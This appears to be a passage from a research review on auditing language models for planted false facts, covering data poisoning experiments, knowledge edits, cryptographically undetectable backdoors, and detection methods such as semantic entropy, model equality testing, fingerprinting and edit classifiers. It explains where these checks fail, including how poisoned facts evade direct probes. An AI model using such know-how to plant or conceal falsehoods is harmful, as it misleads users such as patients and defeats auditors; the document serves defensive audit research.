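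The test samples several answers to one question, ten in their main experiments. Software then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c .$$

If the ten answers split into groups of five, three and two, $H$ is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. If all ten mean the same thing, $H$ is zero, even if their wording differs.

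Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, and the best of the alternatives they compared reached about 0.70. It needs no reference answers, so an auditor who has none can still use it. But Farquhar and colleagues state that it does not cover answers that are consistently wrong because the model learned from false data.

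An altered fact that the model repeats consistently is one of those excluded cases. If the acetaminophen model answers 8,000 mg ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a model that gives the correct dose every time. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign that an answer is more trustworthy and suggests the method as a safety gate for hospitals. Such a gate would stop many invented doses, but not an altered dose that the model gives every time.

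Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly such checks do on stable errors. For each trivia or science question, they sampled 15 answers besides the model's default answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across two sets of questions and four models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

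| Check | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy collapses partly by definition, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. The other two rows are more informative, because the model's own probabilities and its judgment of its own answer could have exposed a stable error. Mostly, they did so only a little better than chance.

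Tan and colleagues studied ordinary errors, not planted ones, so applying their result to altered facts is an inference. It seems safe for a strong edit, since the edit is meant to make the false answer more probable. They also found that unstable errors became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Because these stable errors occur without tampering, a stable false answer doesn't prove that a model was altered.

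Another check that needs only a model's text is to prompt the model to state its confidence. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false output on 17 datasets and found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly with the model and the task. Access to the model's probabilities or internal activations raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results.

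Asking a question repeatedly is more useful when a manipulation only partly worked. In the experiment by Churina and colleagues, models whose training texts were half false gave the false answer about 30% of the time, so sampling them repeatedly would often produce both answers. Rephrasing the question can also produce contradictory answers if an edit is weak. When Chen and colleagues planted specialist claims in Llama-3 8B, the claims carried over to fewer than half of the rephrased questions. An auditor who sees such contradictions knows that something is wrong with the model's knowledge of the fact, but unaltered models contradict themselves too.

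### Why general test scores barely move

An altered fact can change a benchmark score only if some of the benchmark's questions depend on that fact. For example, in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body, and another on matching documents that put it, correctly, on the left. On 12 new questions about the spleen's position, the first copy always favoured the false answer and the second always favoured the true one.

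Both copies were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Only six questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. The copy with the false belief answered both correctly. If it had got both wrong, its score would have fallen by about 0.014 percentage points, far less than the scores varied between repeated training runs.

The model's MMLU score fell from 77.4% before the extra training to 69.3% after training on the false documents, but it fell almost as far, to 69.6%, after training on the true ones. Most of the loss therefore came from the retraining itself, since models commonly forget things when they train further on a narrow set of texts. An auditor who had only the original model for comparison would see an eight-point drop and could easily blame it on tampering.

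Comparing an altered model with the original can also hide a difference. In a separate pair of models, Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy on a false capital for Spain and the other truthfully. When the prompt included five worked examples, the falsely trained copy scored 72.1% on MMLU, the same as the original model. The truthfully trained copy scored 73.2%, a difference visible only to someone who had trained that second copy.

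Perplexity is even less suited to finding one altered fact because it averages over every token in a long text, the same problem that came up with the test by Han and colleagues.

### When the answer and the decision disagree

People also judge a model by the work they use it for. Tian and Rizoiu used a game called Guess the Capital to test whether a false answer to a direct question predicts a wrong decision. They trained two matched copies of each of eight models on texts that differed only in the capitals they named for the target countries. One copy saw the true capital and the other saw a false one, as in "The capital of France is Berlin". In the main comparison, they added 1,000 of these statements for each target country. They used no trigger, and none of the texts mentioned the game.

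The game uses a board of eight cards, one for the true capital, one for the planted false capital and six for other cities. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the seven answers, so any change in the card picked must come from the model's answers.

For the direct probe, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the true and false capitals. The first column of figures shows how often the falsely trained copy favoured the false capital. The other columns show which card the game selected.

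| Model | False capital favoured, direct probe | False card, truthful training | False card, false training | True card, truthful training | True card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
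| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

When probed directly, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, yet the share of games that ended on the false card rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An auditor who only watched the models play would have seen little sign of the false belief, even though a direct question exposes it.

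Part of this gap comes from the rule for picking a card. The true and false capitals call for different answers on exactly four of the seven questions, and the false card usually needs at least three of those four to beat the true one. In the smallest model, the answer to a single question of this kind matched the false capital 42.4% of the time. If the four answers were independent, at least three would match it about 21% of the time, close to the 21.3% in the table. (The same estimate is less accurate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where it gives 3% against an actual 5.6%.) A decision based on one answer would have been wrong more often. But the rule doesn't explain the fall from 100% on the direct probe to 42.4% on a single yes-or-no question, so the gap is partly real.

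The wrong decisions also didn't clearly reveal the planted fact. After false training, Gemma-2-9B chose the true capital 26.4 percentage points less often, but chose the false one only 10.3 points more often. In the remaining errors, it chose unrelated cities. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best match can be a third city, which looks like an ordinary mistake to an auditor.

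### Facts that pass the direct question

The opposite failure, in which a direct probe misses an altered fact, is more worrying for anyone who relies on such probes. Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements to 500 per country and looked at the two smallest models. Each model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an auditor would have cleared those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the 0.5-billion model switched from the true card to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the 1.5-billion model. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on only about 3 games at the smaller size and 1.5 at the larger.

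A model can pass the same question after truthful or false training, even when the probabilities behind its answer differ greatly. For the facts that passed in the smaller model, the true capital led by 18.4 nats per token after truthful training (a nat is a unit of log-probability), so each token of its name was on average about 100 million times more probable. After false training, the lead was 0.15 nats, or about 16%. This analysis was done after the fact on two very small models, and it does not establish how often this happens in larger ones.

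Whether a model gives the false answer also depends on the form of the question. In a smaller experiment with 12 countries, Llama-3.1-8B named the false capital for 6 of them when asked for a city and for 11 when asked for a sentence. Qwen2.5-1.5B named it for 11 when asked for a city and for none when asked for a sentence. An auditor who used only one form of question would have missed either about half of Llama's false capitals or all of Qwen's.

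Some falsehoods appeared only when the model had to state the altered fact before giving another answer. One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin. When asked only for the currency used in Chile's capital, it answered with the Chilean peso. When told to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Only four questions met the researchers' strict conditions for this test, so the result shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence of how common it is.

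Later correction can also hide damage. In one study, researchers replaced every true statement about the target capitals with a false one, then trained the model on the true statements again. The model again favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game it was right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than picking a card at random, while a model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same correction. The damaged model rarely chose the false capital, and its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative. When the researchers instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, the model kept most of its ability to play after correction (82.7%). The severe result comes from three runs of one small model, and similar tests on other models were inconclusive because the truthfully trained copies also lost the ability to play.

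### A false story without its number

Questions about capitals have one right answer. To test something closer to real misinformation, Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind over fires, and 24 of them were charged with lighting fires deliberately.

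The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. (Their main text names a Qwen3.5 model, but the appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B.) The posts made up under 2% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave three copies per condition 12 prompts asking for summaries, opinions and briefings. Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that didn't mention arson.

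Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. An auditor who searched for the false number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

A follow-up varied the number and the wording separately. When the training text gave the correct number, 24, but described arrests for arson, 58% of answers repeated the claim. When it gave the false number but described charges, no answer mentioned arson arrests. The model therefore learned the claim from the wording, and checking the number alone would not catch it.

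This is the most realistic part of the work, but it has the least evidence. It covers one claim, and results varied widely among the three copies trained on the false posts, which made the assertion in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers. The capital experiments are carefully controlled but less realistic. In the small Qwen models, the false statements made up about 35% of the training tokens, far more than an attacker could expect to place in a developer's corpus. None of the experiments changed a fact by editing a model's weights directly. The figures show that a model's decisions can be inconsistent with its answers, but they don't estimate how inconsistent they would be in a deployed system.

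### What cryptography proves about hidden behaviour

More questions, or better ones, might overcome all these obstacles. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors no feasible number of questions is enough. In the paper's setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company keeps a secret key that lets it flip the classifier's decision on any input by changing the input slightly. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure that lacks the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

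The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody else can feasibly forge one. The company adds a signature checker that treats one part of every input to the classifier as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker determines the output. Otherwise, the classifier gives its original output. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

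This works for any classifier, assuming one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The proof covers an auditor who can only query the classifier. Someone who could read its code might notice the signature checker, but still couldn't set it off.

Even an auditor with every weight and all the training data can't detect the second construction. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This proof assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard to solve, and it applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept. It doesn't cover transformers, in which training adjusts every layer.

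Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot get this kind of protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and recover the rule that defines it. In tests on four language models, attackers and defenders both succeeded on an easy secret rule and both failed on a hard one. The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor normally doesn't, and it concerns working out what the trigger is, not detecting that one exists.

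Neither proof covers a false fact without a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition requires the inputs that set off the backdoor to be vanishingly rare in ordinary use. "What is the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen?" is an ordinary question, and the altered model answers it wrongly for everyone who asks. An auditor with a list of the million facts and their correct answers could find the error by asking about all of them, without breaking any cryptography.

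The cryptographic guarantee limits whom an attacker can mislead. If the false dose appears only when the input carries a valid signature, a patient who types the question will usually get the correct dose. To mislead that patient, the attacker would need to add the signature to the question, for example through an application that passes questions to the model. Otherwise, the falsehood has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, where anyone who asks the right one and knows the true answer can find it.

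## What can be found by checking answers against an outside reference?

An auditor can check a model's answers against a trusted copy of the model, a source of facts such as a drug label, or a second model. A second model is the easiest to obtain, but comparing answers with it can only show that the two models disagree.

Ordinary errors are much less of a problem if the auditor has a trusted copy of the model. The copy and the deployed model will get mostly the same questions wrong, so the auditor can concentrate on the answers that differ.

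### Comparing two sets of answers

Identical copies of a model often word their answers differently because the software picks tokens partly at random, so an auditor can't just check that the texts match. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests statistically whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model.

Their test counts the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. If $\bar{k}$ is the average count over many pairs of answers, the distance between the trusted copy and the service is

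$$D=\bar{k}_{\text{copy, copy}}+\bar{k}_{\text{service, service}}-2\,\bar{k}_{\text{copy, service}}.$$

Suppose two answers from the copy share 20 tokens on average, two from the service also share 20, and an answer from the copy and one from the service share 15. Then $D = 20+20-30 = 10$. For identical models, $D$ should be close to zero. To see how large $D$ gets by chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, and recompute $D$ many times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as large as the real one, the difference is statistically significant.

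Gao and colleagues first ran the test on models they had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise weights to save memory). The median detection rate was 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, counting each model served by each provider as one endpoint. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

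The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so ordinary fine-tuning detectably changes answers on unrelated subjects.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, found that the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually about 5%, no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between instances of the same model running on different software.

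An auditor who can run the trusted copy locally can also use a test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025). The test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the service's tokens by the probabilities the copy gives them. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. The test needs the copy's probabilities, but only text from the service.

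### An audit at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit of resellers that advertise an expensive model but may pass customers' questions to a cheaper one. The auditor needs access to both the official service and the reseller, and reads only their answers.

The auditor first asks the official model to propose obscure numerical facts in 15 subject areas, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and chromosome counts. The auditor turns each fact into a short question, called a probe, asks the model again under slightly different settings, and keeps the probe only if the answer stays the same. In most cases, the auditor also discards probes that a small, cheap model answers in the same way. One probe for GPT-5.4 asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and its stored answer is 126 °C. The stored answers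 don't have to be true. A mistake the official model reliably repeats is useful because other models are less likely to make it.

The questions should be hard but not too hard, which Fang and colleagues tested on four models. On common facts, other models matched the official model's answers 78% to 96% of the time, so those answers did little to identify it. On very obscure facts, the official model matched its own earlier answers only 39% to 45% of the time. Near the edge of its knowledge, it matched itself 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched it 44% to 79% of the time.

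The auditor then calibrates by asking the official model all the retained questions again and counting how often its answers differ from the stored ones. From this count, the auditor calculates $p_0$, a 99% upper confidence bound on the model's true rate of disagreement with itself. A model whose answers vary more gets a higher bound, which protects its honest resellers from false accusations.

Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller. If $k$ of its $n$ usable answers differ from the stored ones, the audit calculates how likely at least that many mismatches would be at a true rate of $p_0$:

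$$\Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j}.$$

It flags the reseller if this probability is below 5%. Numerical answers count as matching if they are close enough, for example within 3 °C for a boiling point or 10% for a drug's half-life.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models. The audit detected all 155 substitutions that a reseller might have a financial motive to make, meaning those where the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier. It flagged none of the 16 controls, in which the supposed reseller was the official model. With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence, if the trials were independent). In September 2026, the team added 28 more controls with new questions and again had no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7%.

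The audit also stayed accurate under changes that an honest reseller might make. Across six combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and retrieved text, it caught all 60 substitutions and flagged none of the 30 genuine models. Model equality testing also caught all 60, but flagged 29 of the 30 genuine models. Those 29 are false alarms for someone looking for swapped models. However, a new system prompt does change the distribution of a model's answers, and Gao and colleagues set out to detect such changes.

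KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. A false-alarm rate of 7% would account for only about two of the seven flags. One audit cost at most $0.67 for the models tested, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

A reseller that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. Fang and colleagues tried four other question formats, including single questions in ordinary conversational wording, and each still detected all ten substitutions it was tested on. Using different formats makes the questions harder to recognise, but the paper does not claim security against a reseller that always recognises them.

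### Would such a test notice one altered fact?

KBF almost certainly wouldn't detect a single altered fact. For Claude Opus 4.6, the auditor had 681 questions, and the official model disagreed with itself on 4.3% of them, or about 29, so the decision rule flags a reseller at roughly 55 mismatches. One altered fact adds at most one mismatch, and only if one of the questions covers it. The questions are also deliberately obscure, while an attacker is more likely to alter something that people look up and act on. KBF didn't flag any of nine quantized endpoints either, which is reasonable in an audit meant to find swapped models.

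Tests that use token probabilities can detect much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" and ask for a one-token reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between requests, partly because servers process several customers' requests together, so the method averages them over repeated requests and compares the averages from two periods.

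This method achieved an AUROC of 0.915 on 290 modified versions of five open-weight models, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But the method only works when an endpoint returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway did.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the answer's first token, A and B, are almost exactly tied. If the model's scores for A and B are $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) is $T$, A is $e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$ times as likely as B. In a perfect tie, each appears half the time. If tampering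 moves the scores apart by 0.01 and $T$ is 0.001, the ratio becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and one of the two tokens practically disappears from the answers.

The auditor sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. About three-quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one such prompt. With five of these prompts and three answers to each, the method detected a single fine-tuning step with an AUROC of 0.87.

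The experiments don't show that a test this sensitive would also catch a knowledge edit. Between them, the two papers tested fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise to them. Most of these changes affect weights throughout the model, which is why an unrelated prompt such as "x" can reveal them. A rank-one edit changes a single matrix, and its formula limits the effect on the keys of other subjects. The edit will usually still have some effect on other prompts, but that effect could be smaller than the normal fluctuation in the probabilities. The results in *Log Probability Tracking* add to this concern, because all the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning.

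Someone who holds the original weights can choose better prompts. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, use the original model's internal activations to select inputs that should be especially sensitive to tampering. For a knowledge edit, the most sensitive prompts are probably those that mention the altered subject, which brings back the problem of guessing what the attacker chose. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), which introduced the task of detecting knowledge edits, left two problems to future work: telling whether a model has been edited at all, and doing so from its outputs alone. The tests described here have made progress on detecting changes in general, but none has demonstrated that it can detect a single altered fact in an otherwise identical model. (An auditor who holds both sets of weights can skip the questions and compare the files' hashes.)

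### Checking answers against a fact base

A collection of facts can be used to audit a model or to screen its answers while people are using it. With screening, auditors don't have to guess which questions would expose a manipulated fact, because a patient's question about acetaminophen triggers a check of the dose in the model's answer.

A knowledge graph, a common form of fact base, stores facts as triplets of head, relation and tail. To check an answer against it, software must extract each claim from the text and put it into the same form. "Adults can take up to 8,000 mg of paracetamol a day" would become (paracetamol, has a maximum daily dose of, 8,000 mg). The software must then match paracetamol to acetaminophen, another name for the same drug, find the matching relation, and compare the two doses. Mistakes can occur at each step. If the extraction drops the word "not" or a condition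 such as "for adults", the software will check a claim the model never made.

Alber and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of misinformation in the training data made a model's answers more harmful, and then built a screen that checks medical answers against biomedical knowledge graphs. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the screen had a recall (detection rate) of 91.9%, a precision (the share of its flags that were correct) of 81.3%, and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 85.7%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 80.3%, but the difference hardly matters here.

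Precision depends on the share of tested answers that are harmful, so it could be far lower in a hospital. If we assume half the answers in the test were harmful, the screen's false-alarm rate would be between 21% and 23%. In a hospital where 10 of 100,000 answers contained a planted falsehood, it would catch about 9 of them and also flag more than 20,000 sound answers. Staff could not review that many by hand and would probably start ignoring the warnings. A practical screen would need a much lower false-alarm rate or would have to cover only a few dangerous kinds of claim, such as maximum doses.

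A screen that flags every claim missing from the graph will flag correct statements about newly approved drugs. If it lets those claims through instead, an attacker who knows what the graph contains can target a fact it lacks. Marking such answers "unverified" may be the least harmful option, but this only helps if people treat the label differently from a warning that the answer is false.

An outdated entry in the graph can be worse than a missing one, because the screen will flag a model's answer that correctly follows a new guideline. When experts disagree, a graph that stores only one view will cause the screen to flag the other, while a graph that stores both will let through whichever view an attacker promotes. Storing the source and date of each fact would let a reviewer see why an answer was flagged. The graph also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can make the screen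 accept a false dose and reject the correct one.

### Asking a second model

A second model can answer almost any question, including many that no fact base covers. The auditor asks both models the same question and looks up the answer only when they disagree. This works well against a knowledge edit in a single model. If someone alters the acetaminophen dose in one company's model, another company's model will probably still answer 4,000 mg.

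The check is much weaker if the falsehood reached both models. Two models adapted from the same altered original may both repeat the false dose. Two models from rival developers may also repeat it if both trained on the same poisoned web pages, and many developers draw on the same public web archive. If both models read the same false document before answering, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is true.

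Shared training data also causes models to make ordinary mistakes on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If half of each model's mistakes came from sources that misled both, both would be wrong on about 2.6%, about ten times as often. Agreement between them would then be much weaker evidence that an answer is right.

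Some indirect evidence suggests that models overlap in this way. Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between 13 models and found that models from the same family usually gave more similar answers than models of similar size from different families. They suggest that factors such as training data explain this better than scale does. Fang and colleagues mention work by Bojie Li that uses wrong answers shared between models to study how the models are related. Neither study measures how often two models would repeat the same planted falsehood, but both are a good reason to choose a second model from a different developer, preferably one trained on different data.

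Unmanipulated models also disagree often enough to create a lot of work. In the KBF experiment, other models differed from the official model on about 4% to 22% of common numerical facts. At those rates, 10,000 random questions would produce between 440 and 2,160 disagreements, probably none of them caused by planted facts. A second model is therefore more useful for checking a short list of important claims than for searching all of a model's knowledge.

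### What a mismatch can prove

Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received answers from a model with a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues recount in their study of token probabilities that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A test that detects changes in a service's answers could have flagged all three, but it could not have shown which one was accidental. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic, with no attacker involved, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

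Most of the changes that auditors find on live endpoints never get a confirmed explanation. The token-probability study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The study based on tied tokens found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One had a clear explanation, because the provider had announced in its public changelog that it had redirected customers to a different model.

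To show manipulation, an investigator needs evidence about the people involved as well as the model, such as records of who changed the weights, when, and on whose instructions. The pattern of the changes can help the investigator decide where to look. If the only difference from the trusted copy is one drug's dose, routine maintenance is an unlikely explanation.

### When no reference is trusted

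An auditor with no trusted copy can record a service's answers now and compare them with later ones. This detects changes made after the recording, but if someone had already altered the model, the false answer becomes part of the baseline. Legitimate updates also make a recording outdated. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 official endpoints after 179 days, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its stored answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor still using the old answers could have accused an honest reseller of swapping the model.

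Several imperfect references can be more reliable than one if an attacker would have had to alter each of them separately. A manufacturer's printed label, a national drug database and a textbook published before the model existed are unlikely to contain the same planted dose. A hospital that can't confirm that any copy of its model is unaltered can use such sources to check the few hundred doses its staff rely on, though this wouldn't show whether the model's other answers are correct.

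## What can be found by looking inside the model?

Researchers with access to a model's internals have recognised edited facts, identified what an edit inserted, and often reversed the edit. Most of these methods depend on knowing which editing technique the attacker used. Backdoors are much harder to find, as are falsehoods that a model learned from text.

### Telling an edited fact from an unedited one

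*Has this Fact been Edited?* defines the detection task. Given a model and a prompt that draws a fact from it, a classifier must decide whether the fact comes from the original training or a later edit. This doesn't require knowing whether the fact is true, so the auditor doesn't need a reference such as a drug label. In principle, the classifier can also distinguish a planted falsehood from an ordinary error, which checking answers for accuracy can't do.

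The experiments used two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion weights), and four editing methods. The first method was the rank-one edit. The second, MEMIT, extends this edit to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The other two, MEND and MALMEN, each train a second network to predict the weight changes. For each combination of model, method and collection of facts, the team attempted 1,000 edits and kept those that also changed the answer to a rephrased prompt, which left between 127 and 878 edits per combination.

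For each prompt, the classifier receives the last layer's hidden state at the last token, where information about the subject and the question has come together, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It uses AdaBoost, a standard method that trains a series of simple decision trees and combines their predictions by vote. Each new tree gives more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, and adding more examples helped little.

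Edited facts stand out because editing tends to make a model unusually confident in them. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that the original GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, while the edited model gave the planted answers 0.87.

The table shows F1 scores from tests in which half the facts were edited, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 66.7%.

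| Editing method | Same model | Fine-tuned version of the model | Fine-tuned version and a different collection of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | 90.7–98.0% | 91.1–95.0% | 82.7–90.8% |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7% | 71.4–79.4% | 70.4–76.8% |
| MEND | 53.6–81.4% | not tested | not tested |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0% | 69.6–75.9% | 6.8–63.7% |

Rank-one edits are easy to recognise in these models, but edits by MEND and MALMEN often aren't. MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, which makes edited facts harder to tell apart from them, and MALMEN raises the probabilities of edited facts only slightly. When the classifier used only probabilities and 100 training examples, its accuracy ranged from 60% for one set of MEND edits to 97% for one set of rank-one edits, compared with 50% for guessing.

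Even a classifier that matched the best result would raise many false alarms in a real audit. The published scores for rank-one edits in GPT-J imply a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. If 10 of 10,000 facts had been altered, the classifier would flag about 150 facts, about 10 of them correctly. A pharmacist could check 150 facts by hand, so the classifier would be useful for narrowing a search.

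### Where the labelled examples come from

To train the classifier, the auditor needs facts already labelled as edited or unedited. A hospital that suspects its model has been edited doesn't have such a list, but it can make one. It downloads the open-weight model that its own was fine-tuned from, edits some facts in that copy, and trains the classifier on the copy's edited and unedited facts.

The middle column of the table shows the classifier's scores when it was trained on edits to the original GPT-2 XL or GPT-J and tested on edits to versions that other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The scores barely fell. They fell further when the test edits also came from a different collection of facts, and for MALMEN edits they collapsed in one direction.

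All these tests assume that the auditor knows the editing method. The classifier was never trained on one method and tested on another, which is a serious gap because an attacker can choose the method. The paper leaves such tests to future work, along with tests on models edited with several methods.

A harder test matched each edited fact with an unedited one that has the same answer. For example, the classifier had to distinguish a planted claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin from the fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. For MEMIT edits in GPT-J, the F1 score fell from 88.7% to 71.3% on one collection of facts and from 77.9% to 72.8% on the other.

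In the case with the larger fall, the classifier still caught 91% of the edits, but its scores imply that its false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to about 64%. It was apparently responding largely to the answer itself. An auditor who checked a medical model this way might find that the classifier flagged one drug's altered dose along with the correct doses of other drugs that have the same figure.

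The signal may also be weaker in newer models. In Meta's 3-billion-weight Llama-3.2, Holmov and colleagues found that the rank-one edit again raised the average probability of the answer, but only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002. The gap between the two averages was 0.34 standard deviations, compared with 3.78 in GPT-2 XL. If both sets of probabilities followed bell curves, a randomly chosen edited answer would be more probable than a randomly chosen original one about 60% of the time in Llama-3.2, and more than 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL. A classifier can use more information than this average, but results from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are weak evidence about current models.

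The classifier doesn't always need white-box access. Cutting the list of probabilities from 1,000 to 10 lowered F1 by less than five points in all but one setting. A customer of a service that returns its top ten probabilities could therefore run a similar check, provided there is an open copy of the model to develop it on.

### Reading the edit from the change in the weights

An edit classifier classifies only the facts that someone thinks to test. An auditor who starts from the weights can avoid some of the guessing about which facts to test, especially with a trusted copy of the model from before the edit.

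*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for attacking privacy. A company may edit a model to remove someone's personal data, and the paper shows that an outsider who has the model from both before and after the edit can work out what the company removed. An auditor can use the same method to find out what an attacker planted.

It follows from the formula for the rank-one edit. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between the edited and original matrices, then $\Delta W=\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, where $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject and $C$ is the covariance of the keys. Multiplying by $C$ cancels its inverse:

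$$\Delta W\,C=\Lambda\,k_*^{\top}.$$

Every row of the product is now a multiple of the edited subject's key. The auditor can run the name of each drug on a hospital's list through the original model, record its key, and see which key points in the same direction as the rows. This works without the attacker's exact prompt because a subject's key depends little on the words around the subject.

When someone has edited $N$ facts at once with MEMIT, the rank of $\Delta W$ (the number of independent directions among its rows) is generally $N$, so the auditor also learns how many facts changed. The rows of $\Delta W\,C$ then lie in the space spanned by the $N$ edited keys. If the columns of $V_N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span this space, the score for a candidate with key $k$ is

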